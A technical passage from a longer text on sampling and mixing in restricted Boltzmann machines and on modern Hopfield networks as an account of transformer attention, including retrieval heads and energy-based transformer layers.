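In this example the machine can match the data exactly, so b still reaches the right value, though much more slowly. Real machines usually can't match the data exactly, and the weights where contrastive divergence stops then don't, in general, maximize the likelihood. Short chains also miss errors far from the data. If the machine has a low-energy region that no chain reaches within k rounds, nothing in the update raises that region's energy.

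Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, compared this method with two others. Persistent contrastive divergence continues each chain from where it stopped at the last weight change, which may let the chain keep up if the weights change slowly. The other method starts every chain from random values. Practitioners avoid random starts because these seem to need too many rounds, but random starts make experiments easier to interpret, since the machine then generates new samples by the same procedure used in training.

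### When mixing is provably fast or slow

No method can produce accurate samples quickly from every restricted Boltzmann machine, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are false. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, proved two results for machines with n visible units:

- **Evaluation:** unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the probability of a given visible state, even to within a factor of e^(Kn), for any constant K.
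- **Sampling:** unless RP = NP, which would give every problem in NP a fast randomized algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can sample from a distribution within 1/12 of the machine's own. The distance here is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event.

Evaluation is hard only because of the constant Z, since the sum over hidden states factorizes and is easy to compute. Both results hold with at most n hidden units, but they allow weights that grow faster than n. They are also worst-case results, so they don't show that the machines people train are hard to sample.

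With weak enough weights, alternating updates mix quickly. Tosh proved this in *Mixing Rates for the Gibbs Sampler over Restricted Boltzmann Machines* by imagining two copies of a machine that start in different states and share their random numbers. When the argument is converted to units of ±1, flipping one visible unit changes a hidden unit's probability of being +1 by at most 2β|J_ia|. Let V be the largest sum of β|J_ia| over the connections of any visible unit, and H the largest for any hidden unit. Each disagreement between the copies in the visible layer then causes at most 2V disagreements in the hidden layer on average, and each of those causes at most 2H back in the visible layer. If 4VH is below 1, the disagreements die out. With 784 visible units and 4VH = ½, 13 rounds are enough to bring the total variation distance from equilibrium down to ¼.

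The condition is very restrictive. With 784 visible units, 500 hidden units and weights of equal size, β|J| must be below 0.0008. Even if every visible unit pushed a bias-free hidden unit toward the same state, it would be in that state only 78% of the time.

Tosh also constructed a slow case with moderate weights. In the notation used here, the machine stores one pattern and its mirror image, with β|J| = ¼ on every connection. If each layer has 100 units and the machine starts a round in the stored pattern, the chance that any unit changes during that round is at most about 4 × 10^−20.

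How quickly a restricted Boltzmann machine reaches equilibrium depends on the signs of its weights as well as their sizes. *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Kwon, Qin and colleagues, 2024) analyses machines with 0/1 units whose weights all equal a constant c divided by the machine's size. The mixing time, which is the number of steps needed to get close to equilibrium, grows logarithmically with size when c is above about −5.87, polynomially at that value, and exponentially below it.

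Feng, Guo and Yang (2026) proved in *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines* that mixing is fast for positive weights, however large. This is consistent with the earlier two-unit machine, which took 485 million updates to relax at a weight of 10, because their units take the values 0 and 1 and their biases are never negative. A positive weight then raises the probability only of states in which both of its units are 1, so the state with every unit on is the most probable and has no equally probable mirror image. In ±1 notation, the same machine has positive biases that grow with its weights. The theorem also requires every nonzero weight to exceed some fixed positive constant, a condition that Feng and colleagues believe is unnecessary. Training normally produces weights of both signs, which the theorem does not cover.

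### What training does to mixing

A machine starts training with weights near zero and mixes in a few rounds. As it learns, its distribution divides into separate regions, or modes, such as one for images of the digit 0 and one for images of 1. Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024), in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, ran 1,000 chains on machines trained on strongly clustered data, including those two digits, human genetic variants and simulated magnets. The chains rarely crossed between clusters in 10,000 rounds. Béreux and colleagues estimated from the crossing rate that equilibrium sampling would need at least one to ten million rounds.

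The mixing time increases unevenly, with a sharp peak each time the machine begins to represent a new mode. Physicists call this critical slowing down. It also occurs in a magnet at the temperature where its atoms begin to align, because the forces that normally restore the balance between possible arrangements become very weak. The peaks are higher in larger machines. They come early in training, when the machine is learning the main directions in which the data vary, and errors in the correlations at that stage can spoil the weights for the rest of training.

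### Machines that work only for a limited time

Decelle and colleagues tested what happens when the mixing time outgrows k. In their main experiments, they trained machines with 500 hidden units on images of handwritten digits. They trained separate machines with k = 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000, starting every chain at random and making about 200,000 weight updates. They saved each machine at many stages of training, then used the saved versions to generate new images from random starts. They scored sets of 1,000 images after different numbers of rounds, up to 100,000, by comparing their correlations, spatial frequencies and diversity with those of real images.

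For machines late in training, the images were best after about k rounds and then got worse. A machine trained with k = 10 produced good digits in ten rounds, with all ten digits about equally common, but longer runs produced too many 1s. With k = 500, the best images came after about 500 rounds. The peak appeared in every quality measure, and the other datasets, which included faces, clothing and genetic data, showed the same pattern.

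To check that slow mixing was responsible, they measured how long each machine took to forget its starting state, and how long runs from random starts took to become indistinguishable from runs from real images. Both times grew during training, exceeding k after about 1,000 updates for k = 10, about 10,000 for k = 500 and about 100,000 for k = 10,000. The peak in quality appeared at around the same stages of training. Earlier in training, image quality rose to a steady level and stayed there.

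The learning rule explains the peak. Training with random starts stops when the correlations after k rounds match the data, and it doesn't constrain what happens in later rounds. In the small machine from before, for example, we can keep J = 3 and train b with ten rounds from random starts. The mean of the visible unit starts at zero and moves slowly, so it reaches 0.4 by the tenth round only if b is about 1.54, whereas the correct value is 0.42. With the trained b, the visible unit is +1 in 70% of runs after ten rounds, as in the data, but in more than 95% after 100 rounds. The excess of 1s in long runs of the digit machine is the same kind of error.

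The convergence proof applies fully to such a machine, but its stationary distribution is a poor model of the data. The machine generates good samples only if sampling stops before it converges, and running it longer makes the samples worse as their distribution approaches the stationary one. The number of sampling rounds is therefore part of the model, because the weights alone don't determine what the machine generates.

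The other training methods gave less useful machines at k = 10. The machine trained with contrastive divergence assigned the data a high likelihood but produced no recognisable digits from random starts, even after 100,000 rounds. Likelihood alone was a bad guide to whether a machine could generate digits. Machines trained with persistent chains produced digits only after very long runs, and needed k = 1,000 in training to match the images that random-start training gave with k = 10.

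The effect also occurs beyond two-layer machines. Erik Nijkamp and colleagues had already described convergent and non-convergent training in models that use a deep convolutional network to compute the energy, and had used short non-convergent runs to generate images. Decelle and colleagues conclude that the two regimes are a general feature of energy-based models trained with this kind of sampling.

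*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) reports a related effect in a Potts machine, whose units can take more than two values. When the machine was trained on biological sequences with a single persistent chain and few rounds per update, its weights overshot their equilibrium values, as b did above. The paper also links the overshoot to the number of chains, since standard training on the same data with about 500 chains showed no visible effect.

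### Getting back to equilibrium

A machine tuned to ten rounds is adequate for generating images, but a biologist who wants to read gene interactions from the weights needs a machine whose stationary distribution matches the data. Béreux and colleagues therefore tried to avoid the slow stages of training. They first fitted a simplified machine whose weight matrix represents only a few main directions of the data, usually no more than four. This fitting problem is convex, so it has no false optima, and the fitted distribution can be sampled directly without a Markov chain. They then continued from those weights with ordinary training using persistent chains.

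With the same number of rounds (k = 100), this gave better likelihoods and a better balance between clusters on the four clustered datasets. It made little difference for faces or for the full set of digits, which form no widely separated clusters. However, the chains fell out of equilibrium again in long training runs.

To sample a finished machine, they saved copies of it from different stages of training and ran them in parallel. Neighbouring copies occasionally swap states, with a probability chosen to preserve detailed balance. A state can therefore pass back to an early copy, where the modes are still joined, cross over, and return to the final copy in a different mode. Parallel tempering, an older method, does this with copies at different temperatures. It works badly when a mode disappears abruptly as the temperature rises, because neighbouring copies then differ too much to swap.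 During training the modes separate gradually, so neighbouring copies stay similar enough to swap. For the same total number of updates, the new method crossed between clusters more often than every alternative tested.

### A chain of easier machines

The better a single energy function fits varied data, the higher the barriers between its modes and the longer it takes to sample. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025), from the company Extropic, calls this the mixing–expressivity tradeoff. It proposes to avoid sampling from one slow distribution by using two to eight Boltzmann machines in sequence. The first receives random bits, and each removes some of the noise before passing its output to the next, as in a diffusion model.

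Each machine is easier to sample because its energy includes a term that penalises states far from its noisy input. This term favours one region, so the machine rarely has to cross between distant modes. With more steps, each step removes less noise, which makes the penalty stronger and the sampling easier. But each machine must still come close to equilibrium, and training typically used about 1,000 rounds per machine. When correlations between successive states showed that a machine was mixing too slowly, the training procedure increased a penalty on dependence between its units.

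The evidence for the hardware is a mixture of measurement, simulation and estimate:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A transistor circuit produces random bits with an adjustable probability and forgets its previous value in about 100 nanoseconds | Laboratory measurement |
| The circuit tolerates normal manufacturing variation | Simulation with the chip manufacturer's models |
| The chained machines generate small black-and-white images of clothing about as well as some standard neural networks | Simulation on ordinary graphics processors |
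| A complete device would use about 10,000 times less energy per image than a graphics processor | Estimate from a physical model of a device not yet built |

The energy estimate multiplies the number of machines, rounds and cells by the energy of one cell update, about 2 × 10^−15 joules. For eight machines with 4,900 cells each and 250 rounds per machine, the total is about 20 billionths of a joule per image. The random-bit circuit uses only part of each cell's energy. The rest, for combining inputs, timing and communication, is calculated. The graphics processor's energy use is also an estimate, based on its rated efficiency, and Jelinčič and colleagues note that this understates its real consumption.

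The advantage of chaining over a single machine is better supported. Both would run on the same cells, so their relative energy use depends mainly on how many rounds each needs, which can be counted in simulation. By this count, the single machine would use several orders of magnitude more energy. Its training was also unstable. As its mixing slowed, the quality of its images levelled off and then declined.

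Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* lists a 2025 prototype, X0, whose circuits sample from simple distributions. It also lists a later test platform that connects the company's chips to an ordinary processor. Neither is the complete image-generating device in the estimate. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) proposes a related design in which the natural motion of a physical system would remove the noise. That design, too, has been shown only in digital simulation.

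Chaining also leaves some of the mixing problem within each machine. In the simulations, adding hidden units without adding connections sometimes made the images worse, and wider machines needed more rounds to benefit from their size. Jelinčič and colleagues therefore expect larger systems to combine such chips with conventional neural networks. In a first simulated test on small colour photographs, a hybrid matched a purely conventional image generator with a neural network about one tenth the size.

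## Transformer attention as an associative memory

With the Hebbian rule, a Hopfield network of N neurons can recall only about 0.138N random patterns. A steeper energy function greatly raises this limit. One network with such an energy function has an update rule that matches attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. The match is exact only under conditions that ordinary transformers do not meet.

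### Steeper energies

Apart from constants, the Hebbian energy is −Σ_μ (M^μ)², where M^μ is again the number of units that agree with pattern μ minus the number that disagree. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield replaced the square with a steeper function F:

E = −Σ_μ F(M^μ).

Researchers call this kind of network a dense associative memory or a modern Hopfield network. Each update sets one unit to whichever value makes the energy E lower, so E never rises and the network must settle, as in Hopfield's 1982 network.

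The eight-unit example from the section on the Hebbian rule, in which three patterns merged into their majority vote, shows the effect of the steeper function. At a stored pattern, M is 8 for that pattern and 4 for each of the other two. At the majority vote, M is 6 for each of the three patterns.

| F(x) | Energy of a stored pattern | Energy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| x² | −96 | −108 |
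| x³ | −640 | −648 |
| x⁴ | −4,608 | −3,888 |
| e^x | −3,090 | −1,210 |

With the square, three fairly good matches outweigh one perfect match and two poor ones. The cube is not quite steep enough to change this. The fourth power makes all three patterns stable and the majority vote unstable.

Capacity grows for the same reason. Dehghani derives the growth for F(x) = x^n by starting the network at a stored pattern and flipping one unit.

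1. M for the stored pattern falls from N to N − 2, which raises the energy by about 2nN^(n−1).
2. For every other random pattern, M is typically about √N in size. The flip therefore changes that pattern's term by an amount of order N^((n−1)/2), with a random sign.
3. With p patterns, these random changes add up to about √p times that amount.
4. The signal outweighs the crosstalk as long as p is below a constant times N^(n−1).

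The constant depends on how many errors are acceptable. If the pattern must have no errors, the limit is about N^(n−1)/(2(2n−3)!! ln N), where (2n−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. For 100 units, this gives about 11 patterns with n = 2, 360 with n = 3 and 7,200 with n = 4. The derivation assumes random patterns, and similar patterns can still merge.

The extra capacity requires extra storage. A power of n multiplies the values of n units together, so the network needs either connections that join n units at once or a separate copy of every pattern. The copies take pN numbers, whereas Hebbian weights take about N²/2 however many patterns they hold.

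In 2017 Mete Demircigil and colleagues used F(x) = e^x. A perfect match then contributes e^N to the sum, while a random pattern typically contributes something like e^√N, so it takes exponentially many random patterns to outweigh the right one. *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) restates the resulting theorem. The network can store about e^(αN) random patterns, where the limit on α depends on how many randomly chosen units are wrong at the start. Below that limit, updating each unit once recovers the pattern with a probability that tends to 1 as N grows.

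| Units wrong at the start | Limit on α | e^(αN) at that limit, for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.347 | 10^15 |
| 10% | 0.184 | 10^8 |
| 25% | 0.065 | 700 |

The figure usually quoted for this network, 2^(N/2), is in the first row. It is the number of patterns that are fixed points, but these may have almost no basin of attraction.

### From the energy to the attention formula

Ramsauer and colleagues extended this network to patterns and states made of real numbers. The state s is now a vector of N numbers, and the product ξ^μ·s = Σ_i ξ_i^μ s_i measures how well it matches pattern μ. They took the logarithm of the exponential sum and added a term that stops the state from growing without limit:

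E(s) = −(1/β) ln Σ_μ e^(βξ^μ·s) + ½|s|² + constant,

where |s| is the length of s. Two-valued units don't need the second term, because their states all have the same length.

To find the update, give each pattern the weight

a_μ = e^(βξ^μ·s) / Σ_ν e^(βξ^ν·s).

This formula is the softmax function. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and a larger β concentrates them on the best match. The gradient of E is s − Σ_μ a_μ ξ^μ, which is zero when the state equals the weighted average of the patterns. The update moves the state to that average:

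s ← Σ_μ a_μ ξ^μ = X softmax(βXᵀs),

where X is the matrix with the patterns as its columns.

The proof that this lowers the energy uses a standard method called the concave-convex procedure.

1. The logarithmic term of E is concave, so it never rises above its tangent plane at the present state.
2. Replacing the term with that plane gives an upper bound on E, which equals E at the present state.
3. The bound is a round bowl, and its lowest point is exactly the new state.
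4. Moving there lowers the bound by half the squared distance moved, and lowers E by at least as much.

All the numbers in the state change at once, and the two-cycles that simultaneous updates can cause in the 1982 network do not occur.

A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. Attention multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query of one token is compared with the keys of all the tokens it may draw on, and the result is an average of their values:

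output = Σ_μ a_μ v^μ, with a_μ proportional to e^(q·k^μ/√d).

Here q is the query, k^μ and v^μ are the key and value of token μ, and d is the number of entries in a key. For all tokens together, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values.

The two formulas are identical if s = q, ξ^μ = k^μ = v^μ and β = 1/√d. In this reading, the query is the damaged pattern that recall starts from, and the keys are the stored patterns. The value is what the memory returns after a match. In a Hopfield network, that is the stored pattern itself.

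### Where repeated updates lead

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the energy converges to its value at some stationary point, a state where the gradient is zero, and that the steps shrink towards zero. The state itself must converge if only finitely many stationary points have that energy. Otherwise, the proof does not rule out the state drifting ever more slowly along a connected set of stationary points. The stationary point may be a minimum or a saddle, where the energy falls in some directions and rises in others.

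Two patterns in a plane, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), are enough to show the main cases. The first update sets the second coordinate to zero, and every update replaces the first coordinate, x, with tanh(βx).

- At **β = 0.5**, every start leads to (0, 0), the average of the two patterns and the only minimum.
- At **β = 2**, starts with positive x lead to x = 0.957 and starts with negative x to −0.957. A start exactly halfway between the patterns still leads to (0, 0), which is now a saddle.
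- At **β = 10**, the two minima are within a hundred-millionth of the patterns.

The change comes at β = 1. This agrees with a general condition in Alswaidan and Varner (2026), *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*: the energy has a single basin when βσ² < 2, where σ is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. In this example σ² = 2, so the condition becomes β < 1.

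With more patterns, the state can also settle near the average of a few similar ones. Ramsauer and colleagues call this a metastable state. The energy always converges, but recall of a single pattern depends on β and on how far apart the patterns are.

### One-step recall and the storage bound

A layer of a transformer applies attention only once, so the speed of recall matters as much as the end state. The relevant theorems use the separation of a pattern,

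Δ_μ = ξ^μ·ξ^μ − max_{ν≠μ} ξ^μ·ξ^ν,

which is how much better the pattern matches itself than it matches any other. Let L be the length of the longest pattern, and let r be the distance from ξ^μ to the query or to the nearby fixed point, whichever is larger. After one update, the distance to the pattern is at most

2(p − 1) L e^(−β(Δ_μ − 2rL)).

This bound is very small if β and the separation are large and the query starts close enough to the stored pattern. If r is more than Δ_μ/(2L), the exponent is positive and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. In the two-pattern example, one update moves x from 0.5 to 0.9999 at β = 10, but only to 0.76 at β = 2.

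For storage, Ramsauer and colleagues require each pattern to have its own sphere, separate from all the others. The sphere must contain a single fixed point to which every start inside it converges. For random patterns of equal length, they prove that with probability 1 − f the network can store at least

√f · c^((N−1)/4)

patterns. The number c depends on β, the length of the patterns, N and f. They evaluate it for two cases, both with β = 1 and a failure probability f of 0.001.

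| N | Length of each pattern | c | Patterns guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.1 | 3.1546 | about 7 |
| 75 | 8.6 | 1.3718 | about 11 |

These numbers are small for a network known for exponential capacity. At N = 75, the 0.138N rule for the 1982 network gives about 10, although the two criteria differ. "Exponential" refers to how fast the guarantee grows with N. If the first case is extended to N = 100, with the length still three times √(N−1), the same formula guarantees about 45 billion patterns. These guarantees are lower bounds, so the true capacity may be much higher.

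The guarantee depends heavily on how long the patterns are, because doubling every pattern's length has the same effect as quadrupling β. In the standard version of BERT, a 2018 language model, each key has 64 entries, so β is 1/8. If its keys were random vectors with a length of about 8, the bound would be less than one pattern. Longer keys would raise the bound, but the keys in a trained model aren't random, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

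### What an ordinary transformer does instead

The equality holds for a single step of a memory whose values are its keys. The convergence theorems also require repeating that step with the keys held fixed. An ordinary transformer differs from this setup in several ways.

| Hopfield network | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|
| Returns an average of the stored patterns | Returns an average of values, which come from a separate matrix |
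| Repeats the update until the state settles | Applies attention once in each layer |
| Keeps the stored patterns fixed | Computes new keys in each layer, from changed tokens and with different weights |
| Replaces the state with the result | Adds the result to the token's vector, through a residual connection |
| Uses one set of matches | Uses many heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, and combines their results |

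The update may no longer converge when the values differ from the keys. In the two-pattern example at β = 2, if the keys stay the same but the sign of each value is reversed, the update becomes x ← −tanh(2x), and almost every starting point ends up alternating between about 0.957 and −0.957.

Ramsauer and colleagues account for attention's values by multiplying the network's output by another matrix. This works if each value is a linear function of its key. But in BERT, the vector for a token has 768 entries and its key has only 64, so a value can contain information that its key lacks.

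The residual connection also changes the energy. Adding the weighted average to the state, instead of replacing the state with it, is a gradient step on the logarithmic term alone. That term has no minimum if any pattern is nonzero, so repeated steps can make the state grow without bound. Transformers control the size of their vectors by means outside this energy, such as normalization.

Alswaidan and Varner write that "every attention head implicitly minimizes" the energy, but their equation sets the keys and values equal, which most heads don't do. Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks*, more carefully limit the match to a single head whose projection matrices leave the vectors unchanged.

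### What trained heads do

An attention head may work like a memory that looks up one stored item, even if it is not exactly a Hopfield network. Ramsauer and colleagues examined this in trained BERT models. For each head, they counted the fewest tokens needed to make up 90% of the total attention weight, then sorted the heads by the median count.

| Tokens needed, out of 512 | Where these heads were common |
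|---|---|
| More than 256 | First layers |
| 65 to 256 | Middle layers |
| 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | Middle layers |

Many heads therefore averaged over much of the text, and even heads in the most selective group could combine up to 16 tokens. Ramsauer and colleagues suggested replacing the broadest heads with fixed averages that depend only on position. For BERT, this would cut the number of weights that determine where a head attends by a factor of about 96.

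They interpret these counts as the sizes of metastable states, but the counts come from a single update. In the two-pattern example at β = 2, a query at x = 0.1 gives the patterns weights of 60% and 40%, so it takes both to reach 90%. Repeated updates would still end near one pattern, which would have a weight of 98%. Broad weights show that a head averages patterns in the single update BERT performs, but not where the corresponding Hopfield network would settle.

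Wu and colleagues later identified a small group of "retrieval heads" that copy a needed token from earlier in the text. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports their finding that switching off these heads sharply reduced factual accuracy on long texts, while switching off other heads did not. *DySCO* (2026) reports that such heads make up less than 5% of the total.

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images. The researchers identified the retrieval heads on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, then switched them off on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to 0% for finding images and 9.1% for finding text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the usual test, which scores heads by literal copying, can miss heads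 that retrieve by meaning.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, classified the tokens that received attention from all 1,024 heads of the language model Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to "sinks", such as the marker at the start of the text, which receive weight when a head has nothing useful to add. Of the rest, about half went to the current token and the 64 before it, and 18% to content words further back. Only a few heads, mostly in layers 15 to 22, helped predict the next word by attending to distant text. They copied what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

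Oskin classified nearly all the heads (1,005) as "diffuse," meaning that no single kind of target dominated a head's attention across the whole test. A diffuse head could still focus on one token at a time.

Attention sinks fit the idea of a lookup table, which has separate keys and values, better than that of a Hopfield network, which uses the same stored patterns for both. A sink's key has to match many queries strongly, while its value has to add almost nothing to the result. If values were equal to keys, a head that put all its weight on the sink would return the sink's key, which cannot be close to zero if it matches strongly.

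Oskin also found that distant retrieval depended on the question and the passage sharing words. When a question described a passage without repeating any of its words, the models found the passage up to 95% of the time at the front of the window. At distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, success fell to between 0 and 16% in every model tested, including one with 70 billion weights. This is a considerable limitation, because a memory that recalls by content should work from a partial description.

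### When one step is better than settling

If the purpose of attention is to reach a stored pattern, it is unclear why transformers stop after one update. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, found a task where stopping after one update works better than continuing. They gave a single attention layer 500 clean vectors from some distribution and one noisy vector, and trained it to recover the clean version of the noisy one. The distribution changed from one example to the next, so the layer had to infer it from the clean vectors.

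The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all possible clean vectors, weighted by their probability given the noisy vector. If the clean vectors all have the same length, this mean approaches the attention formula as their number grows, with β equal to one divided by the variance of the noise. The trained layers came close to the lowest possible error. Their learned matrices were nearly multiples of the identity, so the keys and values were almost the same vectors up to scale, as the Hopfield interpretation requires.

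The two-pattern example shows why further updates can make an estimate worse. Suppose the original is x = 1 or x = −1 with equal probability, the noise has variance 0.5, and the observed value is 0.1. There is then a 60% chance that the original was 1. One update at β = 2 gives 0.197, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error, 0.96. Repeating the update until it settles gives 0.957 and raises the expected squared error to 1.54, because the settled state is close to one stored pattern even though there is a 40% chance that the other was the original.

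Smart and colleagues saw the same effect with points on a circle, where repeated updates could move the estimate to a distant minimum that no longer depended on the query. Their results support the connection between attention and the energy, but are evidence against treating attention as unfinished recall. They designed the tasks so that one layer could solve them, and they leave open whether deeper transformers perform several such updates.

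### How context changes recall

Language models often perform a task better after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, explain this as a change in how well memories are separated. In their model, context adds a bonus to the match score of each relevant memory before the softmax. If the correct memory leads every other by a gap g, its weight is at least

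1/(1 + (p − 1)e^(−βg)).

A gap of 16/β is enough to give the correct memory 90% of the weight among a million memories. When the query alone produces too small a gap, helpful context can widen it.

A simplified version was tested on Llama-3-8B. The stored patterns were the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token. To represent the context, the change that the examples made to the model's internal vector for a query was averaged over many queries. This average was then added to the vector for a query without examples.

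On a film-review task with two possible answers, the simple sum reached about 86% accuracy, the best result from a search over layers and strengths of the added vector. The model reached about 95% when it saw the examples in the normal way. In a separate test of factual recall, correct examples in the context strengthened the right answer, and wrong examples moved probability towards competing answers.

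In the full theory, the memories being recalled also change the context signal. The theory proves that there is a single fixed point when this feedback is weak enough, but not that the system reaches it from every starting state. The test on Llama left out the competition between memories, and also the feedback, because a transformer layer has no such loop. The test therefore shows that examples act partly like a vector added to the query, as earlier work on "task vectors" had also found, but it is not evidence that anything in the model converges to a fixed point.

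### The case for keeping the analogy

Defenders of the Hopfield reading can accept most of these limits. A single head compares a query with stored keys, and the theory correctly describes how the head's selectivity depends on β and the separation of the keys. They also argue that the theory is useful for designing new layers, which can be built to meet the theory's conditions.

Ramsauer and colleagues built several Hopfield layers. One classified each person's immune status from about 300,000 receptor sequences and scored 0.832 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The next best method scored 0.825, a difference well within the margin of error. On 75 small datasets, a network with a Hopfield layer had the best average rank, but its lead over the next three methods was not statistically significant.

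Softmax gives every pattern some weight, so recall is never exact. Santos and colleagues used the energy to fix this, replacing softmax with functions that give zero weight to patterns whose match scores fall far enough below the best one. With one of these functions, the two-pattern network at β = 2 reaches exactly 1 in a single update from any x between 0.25 and 1, whereas with softmax it settles at 0.957. They also proved that exact recall is compatible with exponential capacity for random patterns.

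*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) starts from a more general Hopfield network that reduces to attention in a limiting case. It uses that network's extra state to design a new attention layer that passes its attention scores on to the next layer.

Alswaidan and Varner added randomness to attention, as the Boltzmann machine did to the 1982 network. Their method takes small steps towards the weighted average of the stored patterns and adds noise, so its long-run distribution is approximately proportional to e^(−βE). It generates new examples from a fixed set of stored ones without training. It has the same difficulty with mixing as a Boltzmann machine. With 100 stored images of the digit 3, a single run moved between basins at β = 200 but stayed in one at β = 2,000. At the higher value, they had to start separate runs near different stored images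 to cover the set.

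## Transformers built to lower an energy

The Hopfield proofs don't cover an ordinary transformer because of a few design choices, and designers can change them. A proof that some energy falls from the first layer to the last has three main requirements:

- Each layer's output must point down the slope of an energy, which restricts the layer's weights.
- The layers must share their weights, or the energy will change from one layer to the next.
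- When all tokens update at once, one token's step must not undo another's progress.

Several groups have built transformers that meet some of these requirements, at a cost in accuracy, computation or flexibility.

### How an energy ties the weights together

Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, work at Microsoft and take up the first requirement. They put attention's learned matrices inside the log-sum-exp energy of the previous section. Let s be the vector of the token being updated, and let x^μ stand for the vectors of the tokens it may attend to, including its own starting value. For one attention head, the energy is

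E(s) = −(1/β) ln Σ_μ e^(β s·W_Qᵀ W_K x^μ).

The dot product in the exponent is the ordinary match between the query W_Q s and the key W_K x^μ. One step down the slope then gives attention:

1. As s changes, the match with token μ changes at the rate W_Qᵀ W_K x^μ.
2. The gradient of E is minus the average of these vectors, weighted by the usual softmax weights a_μ.
3. A step of size 1 against the gradient moves s to s + W_Qᵀ Σ_μ a_μ W_K x^μ.

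This is attention with a residual connection, but the query and key matrices determine the other two. It averages the keys, so the values must equal the keys. The output matrix, which converts the average back into a token vector, is the transpose of the query matrix. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer*, derive attention in a similar way and remark that leaving the value matrix unconstrained makes a model more flexible. They also show that replacing the log-sum-exp with a sum of squared matches gives linear attention, which needs less compute. Without the learned matrices, the energy for linear attention has the quadratic form of Hopfield's 1982 network.

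The feedforward layer, which transforms each token separately, needs its own constraint on the weights. In the Llama models that Xu and colleagues used for comparison, this layer computes W_D[(W_G x) ∘ σ(W_U x)], where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and σ is a smooth function. The matching energy is −(W_G x)·φ(W_U s), where σ is the derivative of φ and x stays fixed at the token's starting value. Differentiating this energy with respect to s puts the transpose of W_U in front, so W_D must equal that transpose, while W_G remains free.

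Together, the ties remove half of the attention weights and a third of the feedforward weights. In a Llama baseline with 134 million weights, this reduces the number in the layers from about 85 million to about 52 million.

The energy also conflicts with rotary encoding, which Llama models use to represent word order. This encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If the rotation were part of the energy, it would appear in the values too, and each token would need a different value for every query that attends to it. To avoid the extra memory this would require, Xu and colleagues used ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each match score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. The penalty doesn't depend on s, so the gradient keeps its form.

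### What a single step proves

Like the logarithmic term in the previous section, the attention energy is concave, so a step against the gradient lowers it, however large the step is. (Xu and colleagues' appendix calls this type of energy convex, but the minus sign makes it concave.)

However, this energy has no minimum. With the earlier patterns (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at β = 2, a state that starts at x = 0.5 moves to 1.26, then 2.25, then 3.25, and keeps growing. Normalization prevents this growth but changes the step, so the simple argument no longer applies. The feedforward energy is not concave in general, and a step of fixed size can overshoot and raise it.

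Even if every layer lowered its own energy, the whole stack might not converge, because each layer has different weights and therefore a different energy. Suppose the state is a single number s, and two layers have the energies ½(s − 1)² and ½(s + 1)². A gradient step of size 1 takes the state to the exact minimum of the current layer's energy, so if the layers alternate, the state jumps between 1 and −1 forever.

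The tokens cause a similar problem within a layer, because they all move at once, as in the two-cycles of Hopfield's network.

### Results with the tied layers

Xu and colleagues trained models based on Llama designs with 86 to 162 million weights, and one larger set based on a design with 256 million weights. They trained each tied model on the same amount of text as its baseline. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, and plotted the results without listing exact values.

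| Part replaced | Steps per layer | Perplexity compared with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | Close, with half the attention weights |
| Feedforward | 1 | Worse, with two thirds of the feedforward weights |
| Attention | 2 | Better in some cases |
| Feedforward | 2 | Still worse, but by less |
| Both | 2 | Comparable, and better in the 256-million setting |

In the 256-million setting, the tied model had two extra layers to make up for some of the weights it had lost. Since Llama normally uses rotary encoding, these comparisons also reflect the change to ALiBi.

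The second step is the part of this design most like Hopfield recall. It updates s again while the other tokens stay fixed, so both steps descend the same energy. Applying an ordinary feedforward layer twice brought little or no gain, and applying ordinary attention twice could make the model worse. But three or more energy steps gave no consistent improvement over two, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training through many repetitions. The trained layers therefore stop long before their state converges.

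In a small test on artificial data, the average error of a tied feedforward network on the smoothest type of data fell from 0.0119 with one step to 0.0092 with two and 0.0086 with four, but was 0.0088 with eight. Two steps took about 65% more computation than one, and eight took more than five times as much as one.

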